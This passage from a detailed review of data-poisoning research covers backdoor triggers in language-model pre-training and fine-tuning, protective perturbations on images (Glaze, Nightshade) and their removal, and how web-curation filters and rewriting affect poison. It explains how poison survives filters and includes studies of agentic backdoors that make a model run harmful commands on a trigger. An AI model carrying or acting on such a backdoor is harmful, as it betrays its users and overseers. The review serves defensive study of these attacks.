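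They don't report how much ordinary text the classifier would also rate as low quality and the filter would therefore remove. But the result matters for the main experiment, because the poison went into the training data after filtering. Much of the clean text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier had selected for educational value. The 0.003% is therefore the share of poison in the finished corpus. An attacker who published such texts on the web would first have to get them past a similar selection.

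The perplexity test is harder to interpret. Bouaziz and colleagues report that the poisoned texts had an average perplexity of 8.6 under a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, with a standard deviation of 1.3 and a minimum of 6.2. This means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 8.6 equally likely ones, which is remarkably low for a jumble of words. The figure would make more sense as the logarithm of the perplexity, in which case the perplexity itself would be about 5,400, but they don't describe it that way. They conclude that a perplexity filter would remove the poison easily, but they don't support this with a figure for ordinary text.

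### Making the poison readable

*SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, much as Wallace and colleagues did, but also penalises unnatural wording and tokens whose embeddings are too similar to the trigger's. On newer models, the paper compares this method with Wallace and colleagues' and with poison that simply contains the trigger, using 50 poisoned examples for each attack.

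The second figure in each cell below is the success rate after five automatic defences have removed the poison they can find and the victim has retrained the model.

| Model and task | Poison containing the trigger | Wallace and colleagues' method | SteganoBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film sentiment | 97.3% → 14.6% | 73.2% → 15.6% | 93.5% → 88.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, film sentiment | 97.2% → 5.6% | 53.4% → 43.5% | 87.2% → 71.5% |
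| Qwen3-14B, offensive language | over 99% → 9.5% | 70.1% → 43.2% | 95.3% → 95.2% |

The rules favoured the defender, who could use a model matching the victim's and was not penalised for flagging clean examples, but the readable poison still mostly survived. Computed text is therefore not always easy to filter out, and the *Winter Soldier* filter result applies to text computed without regard for readability.

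The two results come from very different kinds of data, though. Xue and colleagues poisoned collections of short, labelled sentences, many of them already awkward, and used them to fine-tune pre-trained models. They did not test a quality classifier for web documents. They asked six doctoral students to look for poison in a list of 100 sentences, one of which was poisoned, and two found it. Xue and colleagues draw no conclusion from such a small test.

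### Training with a different tokeniser

Xue and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on tokenisers. They computed 50 poisoned film reviews for one model and trained other models on those reviews.

| Poison computed on | Success with the same tokeniser | Success with a different tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 93.5% (RoBERTa) | 5.5% (BERT) |
| BERT | 92.4% (BERT) | 6.4% (RoBERTa) |
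| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 96.3% (Qwen1.5-1.8B), 97.2% (Qwen1.5-7B) | 7.9% (Llama-3.2-3B) |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 98.1% (Qwen1.5-1.8B), over 99% (Qwen1.5-7B) | 4.8% (Llama-3.2-3B) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | over 99% (Llama-3.2-3B) | 3.9% (Qwen1.5-1.8B), 11.2% (Qwen1.5-7B) |

The attack mostly failed with a different tokeniser. A clean sentiment model also makes mistakes (about 5% of the time in Wallace and colleagues' experiments), so ordinary errors may fully account for some of the figures in the last column.

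Xue and colleagues conclude that the poison works only with the tokeniser it was made for. But in every failed test, the model family changed along with the tokeniser, and model families also differ in their pre-training data and embeddings. The poison's replacement tokens had to be dictionary words, and many common words are single tokens in both vocabularies, so differences in how the tokenisers split words may not be the main cause of the failures. Xue and colleagues did not isolate the tokeniser's effect, which would require pre-training the same architecture on the same text with two tokenisers and then fine-tuning both models on the same poison.

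For pre-training, the 2025 version of *Winter Soldier* assumes that the attacker knows the victim's tokeniser and leaves transfer to other tokenisers to future work. The conference version assumes only that the attacker knows the victim uses a transformer, but its secrets still come from the vocabulary of the victim's tokeniser.

An attacker can often find out which tokeniser a model uses, since developers of open models publish theirs and OpenAI has released several. Xue and colleagues suggest sharing such details with fewer people. This could help a company that buys training data for a private model, but not one that releases its models openly. The poison may also have no effect on a model from another family, so an auditor who checks the data with such a model may wrongly conclude that the data are clean.

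An attacker who posts poisoned text on the public web has a harder task, because many developers may collect it, years apart and with different tokenisers. Poison computed for one tokeniser may have no effect on models that use another.

### Ordinary phrases

An attacker can avoid most of these difficulties by writing normal text that contains the trigger. This text is already valid, so the attacker doesn't have to deal with the gaps between embeddings. Tokenisation also does little harm to the trigger, because a phrase usually becomes the same tokens each time it occurs, apart from small differences caused by details such as a capital letter or a missing space at the start of a document. A different tokeniser produces different tokens, but they still match between training and later use, when somebody types the phrase. Normalisation matters only if it removes a detail that the trigger depends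 on.

Wallace and colleagues, Bouaziz and colleagues, and Xue and colleagues all compared computed poison with plain examples that contained the trigger or the secret. Before any filtering, the plain examples were at least as effective per example in almost every case. However, a defender who suspects a phrase can find plain examples by searching for it, and Xue and colleagues' table suggests that automatic defences can also find repeated triggers in a small labelled dataset.

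Defenders may find that weakness harder to exploit in pre-training, where the collection is vastly larger and has no labels to check. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that, with 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, three of four attacks had a measurable effect even after post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. A simple denial-of-service attack, which aims to make the model useless, needed only 0.001%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) includes a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German after a trigger, which is easy to measure because a test only has to identify the language.

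Text can influence a model without any trigger. *Small edits, large models* (2026) studied a real campaign in which a small group of volunteers made 125 edits to Wikipedia, and found a measurable effect on language models' answers, limited to the topics of those edits. The study does not describe a backdoor, but a filter that looks for jumbled or surprising text would be unlikely to remove an ordinary encyclopaedia sentence.

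## Images after resizing, compression and augmentation

Rounding weakens an attack on images only slightly, because a pixel, unlike a word or category, almost always has a valid value close to the one the attacker computed. Resizing, compression and random cropping can weaken the attack much more, because they remove some kinds of pattern entirely.

### Saving an image in 8 bits

An image file stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which models usually rescale to between 0 and 1. Neighbouring levels are then 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. If an attacker adds 0.001 to a value stored at level 100, the result is level 100.255, which the file stores as 100, so the change disappears. Adding 8/255 gives level 108, which the file stores exactly. A change to a stored value survives if it is larger than half a level, which is just under 0.002.

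Attacks on images often change each value by up to 8 or 16 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, while rounding adds an error of at most half a level. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Changing each by 8 levels moves the image a straight-line distance of about 443 levels, and rounding typically adds an error of about 16 levels. In the 500-word example, by contrast, randomised rounding moved the vector by three times its own length.

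### What resizing, JPEG and cropping remove

Suppose an attacker adds faint vertical stripes to an image by brightening some columns of pixels by 8 levels and darkening others by 8. The table shows how much of the pattern remains where the attacker put it. A negative figure means the pattern has reversed.

| Width of the stripes | Saved in 8 bits | Halved in size by averaging | Shifted by one pixel |
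|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 100% | 0% | −100% |
| 8 pixels | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Halving the image replaces each block of four pixels with its average, so the narrow stripes cancel out. The wide stripes keep their full strength. Random cropping cuts off part of the image and shifts the rest, which matters most to a perturbation that depends on exact positions. (A network that recognises narrow stripes anywhere would still respond to them after the shift.)

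JPEG compression also removes fine patterns. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), a paper on defending trained models, describes the steps. The software separates brightness from colour, lowers the resolution of the colour information, and splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It then represents each block as a mixture of patterns, from coarse to fine, divides the strength of each pattern by a constant, and rounds the result to a whole number.

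Suppose JPEG divides the strength of a coarse pattern by 10 and that of a fine pattern by 100, then rounds the results. If neither pattern occurs in the original block and the attacker adds both at a strength of 40, the coarse pattern becomes 4 and survives. The fine pattern becomes 0.4, which rounds to 0. JPEG rounds fine patterns this heavily because people hardly notice them, and attackers who want an invisible perturbation often use fine patterns for the same reason.

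*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examines how JPEG compression affects poisoned images. Textual inversion teaches an image generator a new object or style from a few example pictures, and the poison is meant to spoil the result. In 50 poisoned images, the changes to the pixel values clustered around two values. After JPEG compression at quality 25, a low setting, the differences from the originals followed a single bell-shaped curve, much like random errors. Apparently, they no longer had the pattern the attacker had designed.

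*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often undid small perturbations but not larger ones. The study tested inputs to an already trained model.

### Attacks on classifiers under ordinary training

Cropping is one form of data augmentation, in which the trainer randomly alters images each time they are used in training. Trainers have good reason to augment images even when poisoning isn't a concern, because it can improve accuracy. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), random crops and horizontal flips raised the accuracy of a common image network from 87% to 95%.

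They reproduced four published attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, and then changed parts of the set-up. Poison Frogs and the convex polytope attack are targeted attacks, and the other two are backdoor attacks triggered by a small patch. Each success rate comes from 100 trials with randomly chosen images.

| Attack | Original set-up | With normalisation, augmentation and SGD |
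|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 92% | 51% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 12% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% |

Normalisation puts pixel values on a standard scale, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a common training method. The paper's main text gives 19% instead of 12% for the convex polytope attack.

The hidden-trigger result is the clearest evidence about augmentation, because the original set-up already included normalisation and SGD. Schwarzschild and colleagues also conclude that SGD makes models significantly harder to poison, but their figures only partly support this. With augmentation, switching from Adam, another training method, to SGD reduced the convex polytope attack's success rate from 37% to 12% but increased that of Poison Frogs from 42% to 51%.

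Three of the attacks poison a pretrained model, and Schwarzschild and colleagues added augmentation to the pretraining. That may have made the model harder to manipulate, so these results don't show that cropping destroyed the poison.

Their benchmark is a more direct test, because the trainer also augments the poisoned images. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 and supplied 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. When the victim trained a model from scratch, five of the six attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. The sixth, Witches' Brew, succeeded 26% of the time on average, with rates from 8% on one kind of network to 45% on the kind the attacker had access to.

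On a second dataset, TinyImageNet, the attacker supplied 250 images. Witches' Brew succeeded in 32% of trials and another attack, Bullseye Polytope, in 44%, although there were only 25 trials. Ordinary training therefore stops many image attacks, but not all.

Small changes to the target image after training can also defeat a targeted attack. In the original set-up, flipping the image horizontally at test time reduced the success rate of Poison Frogs from 92% to 7%, and that of the convex polytope attack from 88% to 40%. An attacker who wants a particular car to be misclassified can't rely on the camera taking exactly the photograph used to compute the poison.

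### Images altered to be unlearnable

Some people alter images to stop others from training models on them. Routine processing may remove this protection as a side effect, or a trainer may find a way around it. The second failure matters less if most trainers would not bother to look for one.

Unlearnable images contain faint perturbations that stop a classifier from learning anything useful. Yu, Zhang and colleagues found in *Availability attacks create shortcuts* that a simple linear model could identify the classes almost perfectly using only the perturbations. If every photograph of a cat contains one faint pattern and every photograph of a dog contains another, a model can get the training labels right by learning the patterns. It then does badly on new photographs, which contain neither pattern.

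The shortcut works only if the patterns reach the model. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) reports that all 12 leading methods tested were vulnerable to simple compression. On average, compression restored the accuracy of models trained on protected CIFAR-10 images. The paper argues that researchers should stop believing that no practical countermeasure exists.

Trainers can also convert images to greyscale, which can remove a colour pattern that is too coarse for JPEG compression to remove. A standard conversion adds 30% of the red value, 59% of the green and 11% of the blue, so a perturbation that raises only the blue value by 8 levels raises the grey value by less than 1. The best form of compression depends on how the maker computed the perturbation, so a trainer may have to try several.

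JPEG compression is routine, so a website that recompresses uploaded photographs could weaken the protection before any trainer downloads them. Converting every image to greyscale is more like a deliberate countermeasure, since it also discards colour that the model could have used.

An owner who protects only their own photographs also faces a difficulty if the trainer has many unprotected cat photographs from other people. Those photographs lack the faint pattern, so the model has to learn what cats look like.

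### Glaze and style imitation

Glaze is a free tool that alters artworks to stop people from imitating an artist's style. An imitator usually fine-tunes an existing image generator on a few of the artist's works. Before training, the generator's encoder converts each picture into a compressed representation. Glaze perturbs the picture so that this representation corresponds to a different style.

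In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. For each artist, they fine-tuned the generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected images and generated pictures for ten prompts. Human judges compared each picture with one from a generator trained on the same artist's unprotected work.

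The success rate is the share of judgements that favour the picture from protected work, averaged over quality and style. A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, while a rate near 0% means it worked very well.

The most effective simple method was noisy upscaling. The forger adds random noise to the protected image, then runs the result through an upscaler, a program designed to enlarge noisy images and restore their detail. The added noise masks much of the perturbation, and the upscaler then removes the noise. The method's median success rate across artists was above 40% against Mist and Anti-DreamBooth and about 40% against Glaze.

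Glaze's makers had already tested JPEG compression followed by upscaling and reported that Glaze resisted it. Hönig and colleagues found that upscaling magnified the flaws JPEG had introduced, and that replacing JPEG with random noise avoided this. They also tried all four of their methods on each prompt and kept the best picture. This "best-of-4" approach did better than training on unprotected work, but the comparison favoured the forger because best-of-4 used four attempts per prompt and the baseline used one.

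Part of Glaze's protection failed even without a deliberate step such as noisy upscaling. Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned models with an ordinary script and no countermeasure. Their judges preferred pictures from models trained on Glaze-protected work to pictures from models trained on unprotected work 30% of the time. They calculate from the original Glaze paper's results that this figure should have been at most 10%. Their script differed from the one in the Glaze paper mainly in its software library, model and settings, none of which an artist can control. The protection still had some effect, since 30% is well below the 50% expected if it had none.

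*Glaze* (2023) warns that future attacks could defeat its protection tool and that forgers can use older, unprotected artworks. It also reports that an attempt to remove the protection by repeatedly smoothing the image failed.

The makers also criticised an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, because its evaluation relied on automatic scores and it worked poorly on contemporary artists who were not well represented in the generator's original training data. Hönig and colleagues used human judges instead, and found that noisy upscaling succeeded about as often for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%). The judges were paid online workers, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part. The researchers argue that ordinary people's opinions matter too, since they might buy the imitations.

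Hönig and colleagues told the tool makers about their results before publishing them. Their main tests used Glaze 1.1.1, and they found that version 2.0 did not stop their methods either. Glaze's makers then released version 2.1, which Hönig and colleagues say protects against the specific attacks they described. *GLEAN* (2024), which proposes another way to remove such perturbations, says only that the update is claimed to be more resistant to attacks that involve noise or loss of information.

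Updating a tool can't protect pictures that people have already downloaded. The forger always acts after the artist and can choose a method that did not exist when the artist published the work. Hönig and colleagues conclude from this that no tool of this kind can be reliable. Their experiments show that particular versions failed, but the general conclusion rests on the forger acting second. A tool may still deter forgers who don't know about these methods, but the protection varied considerably from artist to artist, and artists can't check how well it works for their own pictures.

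### Nightshade

Nightshade comes from the same team as Glaze but is meant to damage a generator for everybody who uses it. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) give the example of dog photographs that make a model generate cats when a user asks for a dog.

The attacker starts with a real photograph $x$ of a dog, captioned correctly, and a generated picture $x^a$ of a cat. If $F$ is the part of an image generator that turns a picture into its internal representation, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

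$$\lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x^a)\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\max\bigl(\lVert\delta\rVert_{\text{LPIPS}}-p,\;0\bigr).$$

The first term makes the dog's representation resemble the cat's. The second penalises changes that exceed a limit $p$ on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to a person. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The picture still looks like a dog, but the model learns to connect the word "dog" with features of a cat.

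Shan and colleagues report that 50 poisoned images gave a success rate of 70–80%, and 200 gave more than 84%. The poison also affected related words, such as "puppy". When the attacker computed the poison on one model and the victim trained a different one, 200 poisoned images still succeeded at least 72% of the time.

These small numbers depend on how much clean data the victim uses. Three of the four models had already been trained, and the victim updated them with 100,000 new images. About 0.1% of the captions in the large web collection that Shan and colleagues examined mention "dog", so such an update would contain about 100 clean images captioned "dog", and the attacker could add as many poisoned ones.

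The fourth model was trained from scratch on one million images, and Shan and colleagues found that the attack needed poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. The full web collection has 600 million images, about 600,000 of them with captions that mention "dog". If the same proportion held there, the attacker would need at least 12,000 poisoned images, which is a tiny share of the collection but too many for one artist to supply easily.

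Nightshade's makers tested several ways to find or neutralise the poison:

- Removing images with an unusually high training loss caught 47% of the poison, while also flagging 10% of clean images.
- Checking whether captions matched images caught the same share of the poison at the same cost.
- Looking for unusual gradients caught less than 32%.
- Replacing every caption with an automatic one reduced the attack's success by less than 6%.

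None of these defences changes the pixels. Shan and colleagues also cropped every image to 512 by 512 pixels, the size they give as the models' input, before computing the poison. These tests therefore don't show how well Nightshade works after a trainer shrinks a larger picture or compresses it again. Nightshade's success across different models suggests that it doesn't depend on one exact model, which is a different kind of robustness.

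LightShed is a program that removes the perturbations Glaze and Nightshade add to pictures. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it converts a picture $x$ into a representation that suppresses the subject and amplifies the regular structure of the perturbation. It then estimates the perturbation, $\hat\delta$, and scores how likely the picture is to contain one. Subtracting the estimate gives a cleaned picture, $x-\hat\delta$. The study applied LightShed to pictures protected by either tool and by both in succession. A trainer who uses such a program is adapting to the protection, because ordinary data preparation doesn't include this step.

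The Nightshade paper gives two replies to the prospect of detection. The first is that a trainer who discards every poisoned image has done what the images' owners wanted. That holds if the trainer filters out the images, but not if a program removes the perturbation and keeps the picture. The second is that any defence would have to process millions or billions of images. This is a real burden, but Shan and colleagues themselves note that developers already run an automatic model over such collections to check whether captions match images.

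Altering images remains popular despite these weaknesses. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed posts from 25 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2026. In the communities devoted to the conflict over AI, 55.8% of the anti-AI actions that people discussed or reported were aimed at web crawling or training data, mainly by altering images in this way. Citing earlier research, Zhang and colleagues note that such protections weaken when trainers adapt or use simple processing such as upscaling. Their own tests of whether poison survives cover only tools that produce text and code, so they don't show how well Nightshade survives routine image processing.

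### Designing poison to survive processing

An attacker who expects processing can allow for it when computing the perturbation. Instead of minimising a loss $L$ on the exact image, the attacker minimises its average over random transformations $t$, such as crops, changes of size and different levels of compression:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb E_{t}\bigl[L\bigl(t(x+\delta)\bigr)\bigr].$$

At each step, the attacker draws several transformations, computes a gradient for each, and follows the average gradient. A pattern that works only on the unprocessed image contributes little to this average. In the stripe example, the narrow stripes keep 100%, 0% and −100% of their strength in the three cases, which averages to 0%, while the wide stripes average about 92%. The search therefore tends to favour coarser patterns, which may be easier to see or do less damage when the image is not processed.

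JPEG's rounding step has no useful gradient, so the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation while computing the perturbation. *Local Gradients Smoothing* reports that JPEG was a much weaker defence against attacks that approximate the gradient this way, although those attacks targeted models that had already been trained.

Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, found that stronger JPEG-style compression greatly reduced the success of invisible backdoor triggers. Removing fine detail from test images also weakened the triggers, which suggests that the backdoors depended on this detail. However, an attacker can also use the compression itself.

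Li and colleagues propose two remedies for the attacker, both using a feature of some image formats that lets the person saving a file keep more detail in some regions than in others. One method keeps more detail where the trigger is. The other uses an unusual distribution of detail as the trigger, so nothing is added to the original picture. The files open normally in standard software, and Li and colleagues report that both methods work.

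Both methods require considerable control over the dataset, because the attacker compresses the clean images as well as the poisoned ones. Somebody who publishes a complete dataset can do this, but not an artist or attacker who adds a few pictures to the web. If the victim compresses the files again with uniform settings, the difference in detail might also become too weak to work as a trigger.

### When resizing creates the poison

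In an image-scaling attack, the poison becomes visible when the image is resized. Some software shrinks an image by keeping a few pixels and ignoring the rest. If it reduces a picture from 1,024 to 256 pixels on each side and keeps one pixel from every 4-by-4 block, the model's input depends on only one-sixteenth of the original pixels. An attacker who alters just those pixels can make the small version show something quite different while the full-size picture looks much the same. A person who checks the full-size file may therefore approve it without seeing the image that the model receives.

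The remedy is to shrink images by averaging all the pixels in each block. Each pixel then contributes only one-sixteenth of the result. Changing the result by 64 levels through a single pixel would require changing that pixel by 1,024 levels, but a pixel has only 256. The attacker must instead alter many pixels in every block, which makes the change visible in the full-size picture.

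## Filtering and rewriting of web text and code

Most of the text that language models learn from in pre-training comes from web pages, and developers discard the greater part of what they collect. Poison planted on a page has to pass through the same steps as everything else before a model can learn from it. Curation pipelines differ in their details, but a typical one works like this:

1. A crawler follows links from page to page and stores what it finds. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive that stores each page as the server sent it, without running the scripts that load further content.
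2. Extraction software strips out code, menus and other surroundings and keeps the text.
3. A language filter drops pages that are probably not in the wanted language.
4. Fixed rules drop pages that do not look like ordinary writing, for example because they are very short, repeat themselves or contain too many symbols.
5. A small classifier scores the quality of each remaining page, and the pipeline drops those below a threshold. Developers train the classifier on examples that stand in for quality, such as Wikipedia articles or educational pages.
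6. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies.
7. In some pipelines, a language model then rewrites the remaining pages.

Zhang and colleagues studied Reddit communities and followed the output of anti-AI tools. They rebuilt four public pipelines: FineWeb, C4, DCLM-baseline and StarCoder2. The first three are named after the datasets they produced, and StarCoder2 is named after a family of code models trained on its output.

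| Pipeline | Material | Steps, in order |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Web text | Blocked addresses, extraction of the main text, language, rules, near-duplicates |
| C4 | Web text | Extraction of the whole page, language, rules for single lines, blocked words, duplicates |
| DCLM-baseline | Web text | Extraction of the main text, rules, duplicates, learned quality score |
| StarCoder2 | Code files | Near-duplicates, machine-generated files, files with very long lines or few letters and digits, markup |

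Most of these filters keep or remove whole pages, although C4's can delete individual lines. A two-line comment under a long article is therefore usually kept or removed with the article, regardless of its content.

### Poison that is already in the corpus

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues measured how much poison it takes to compromise a model once the poison has passed all these steps. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears in its input, then produces gibberish.

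They measured gibberish by its perplexity, and text was visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size ended training with an increase of more than 200.

The larger models also trained on far more clean text, because each model's training data contained about 20 tokens per parameter. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might make up for the dilution. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 600-million-parameter model needed about the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on half or twice the usual amount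 of text. Clean text may do little to weaken the backdoor because it never contains the trigger.

Curation aside, the result is limited because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training. In a separate experiment, the backdoor switched the model's language, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

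All the poisoned documents were in the training data from the start. A document on a real web page that consisted largely of random tokens would first have to pass a language filter, several rules and perhaps a quality classifier. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says an attacker's main difficulty was already getting material into a training set, rather than producing enough of it. The experiment shows what 250 documents can do once they are in the training data, but it doesn't estimate how many an attacker would have to publish for that many to get through the filters.

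### Comments under web pages

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate the probability that a web page will carry an outsider's short comment into the filtered data. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the probabilities that the page has comments, that the comment is still there after extraction, and that the page passes the filters.

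They did not post anything on real websites. They took pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025, replaced existing comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, and processed the pages with the software behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. They detected comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages, and 71.9% of the substituted comments survived extraction. Of the pages that still had their comment, 28.8% passed the fixed rules, 40.4% of those passed the English filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier, which leaves 5.5%. Together,

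$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013.$$

A page picked at random therefore has about a 0.13% chance of carrying the comment into the corpus. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference.) To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about

$$\frac{250}{0.0013}\approx190{,}000$$

pages, or 167,000 at the higher rate.

This calculation combines results for two different kinds of poison. The documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is perhaps 50 tokens. The 250 comments would therefore contain about a thirtieth as many poisoned tokens as 250 documents, and neither study shows that this would be enough. Longer comments full of random tokens might have the same effect as the original documents, but the filters might also remove them more often. The figure of 190,000 is best treated as a rough order-of-magnitude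 estimate.

The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Most of the 190,000 attempts fail because the page has no comments, and about 6,300 comments that appeared on pages would yield the same 250 documents. However, some pages with comments don't let everyone post. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. If that share applied here, the chance of inclusion would fall to about 0.03% and the number of attempts would rise to more than 800,000. Moderators and spam filters, which the simulation leaves out, would reduce the chance of inclusion further.

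Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). The comparison is less informative than it sounds because the Wikipedia figure is a share of the finished corpus, while 0.13% is a share of the pages before filtering. An attacker could also reach 0.13% only by trying every page in the crawl.

### Advertisements and repeated rewording

Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they hardly ever reach a corpus. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, because the advertisements appear only when the page's scripts run, and Common Crawl does not run them. None of the slots contained a text advertisement.

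Some other crawlers do run scripts, so Graf and colleagues revisited 10,000 pages with one that does. Most of the ad slots now filled, but 76% displayed their contents in a separate frame that the surrounding page cannot access. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was all automatic topic suggestions or stray code rather than advertisers' writing. The test covered advertisements that networks place automatically but not sponsored articles, which the site's owner chooses and which look like ordinary text to a crawler.

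Graf and colleagues tested whether feedback could help poisoned comments survive filtering. They had a language model write a comment, ran the page through the pipeline, told the model whether the comment had survived, and let it try again. Survival did not rise significantly over successive rounds, which makes sense if filtering depends mainly on the rest of the page. Before the feedback rounds, pages with genuine comments passed the filters only slightly more often than pages with poisoned ones (7.2% compared with 5.5%).

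The same fact limits the defender, because tightening a page-level filter enough to remove the comment would also remove good articles. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software should separate comments from the main text and either delete them or filter them on their own. They also suggest that a pipeline could compare copies of a page from different crawls and look more closely at text that visitors added in between. They do not test either measure.

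### When a model rewrites the page

Rewriting can remove poison that passed every filter, because the model then trains on different words. Developers use it to improve noisy text and to get more training data from the same pages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two versions, in which a model turns Common Crawl documents into either higher-quality prose or questions and answers. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used rewriting to produce a dataset of 486 billion tokens. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a company's account of its own method, describes rewriting as one part of the system that prepared 7 trillion tokens for a commercial model by ArceeAI.

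To test how rewriting affects poison, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed all the filters, split them into paragraphs of at most 225 words, and had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each one in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison on the page | Pages tested | What had to survive | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 257 | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 310 | Exact repetition | 1.0% |
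| Harmful answers after a trigger | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than its rival | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning, so a plain claim usually survives it, but random characters have no meaning to preserve. In the harmful-answer attack, the content of the answers survived on 70.0% of pages, but the trigger survived on only 6.7%. Rewriting therefore destroys most of these backdoors but usually leaves the harmful text, which the model may still learn from as it would from any other text.

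If a pipeline rewrote every page and discarded the originals, these rates and the earlier estimate imply that an attacker would need about 285,000 attempts to get 250 claims into the corpus, compared with 190,000 without rewriting. For random characters, the number would exceed 15 million. Rewriting would therefore greatly hinder the attack that Souly and colleagues tested but only slightly hinder propaganda. The calculation does not hold if the developer mixes the rewritten text with the original pages, because the originals still contain the poison.

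A triggered backdoor can remain after a model paraphrases the training examples. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, studied fine-tuning, where datasets are small enough to rewrite every example with safety in mind. They tested five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Without a defence, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests 74.6% of the time on average. Paraphrasing the examples before fine-tuning reduced this to 41.0%.

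The best method reduced the attack's success rate to 30.7%. For each training example, it looks up similar examples in a collection known to be harmless and shows them to the rewriting model as a guide. In one test, this extra step raised the total time for rewriting, training and testing from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that showing the model harmless examples always makes a harmless rewrite more likely, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the rewrite will be harmless. The method also needs a trustworthy collection, which is easier to find for short instructions than for the whole web.

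### What is left after post-training

Poison that reaches the corpus may influence the pre-trained model, but its effect may then fade during post-training. Graf and colleagues tested this with claims that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models from scratch on data containing the claims, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model preferred the favoured side when 0.1% of the training tokens were poison.

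| Parameters | After pre-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. These claims were written as a labelled conversation between a user and an assistant. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels, so that the poison looked more like ordinary writing, the effect on the largest model vanished after tuning (−0.3 points). Each pair of rivals had only 20 test questions, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

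Comments could not realistically poison anywhere near 0.1% of tokens, because a comment is a small part of its page. At 0.001%, the largest model's preference still shifted by 11.2 points after pre-training, but by only 2.3 points after tuning.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend, with the backdoor succeeding more often in larger models. They planted a backdoor to make an AI agent run a harmful command when it encountered a trigger, then gave the model three stages of clean post-training. When 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned, the backdoor worked on 13.1% of test prompts in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% in the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% in the one with 4 billion. A prompt counted as a success if the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. With another kind of trigger, the largest model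 reached only 10.5%, but success again rose with size.

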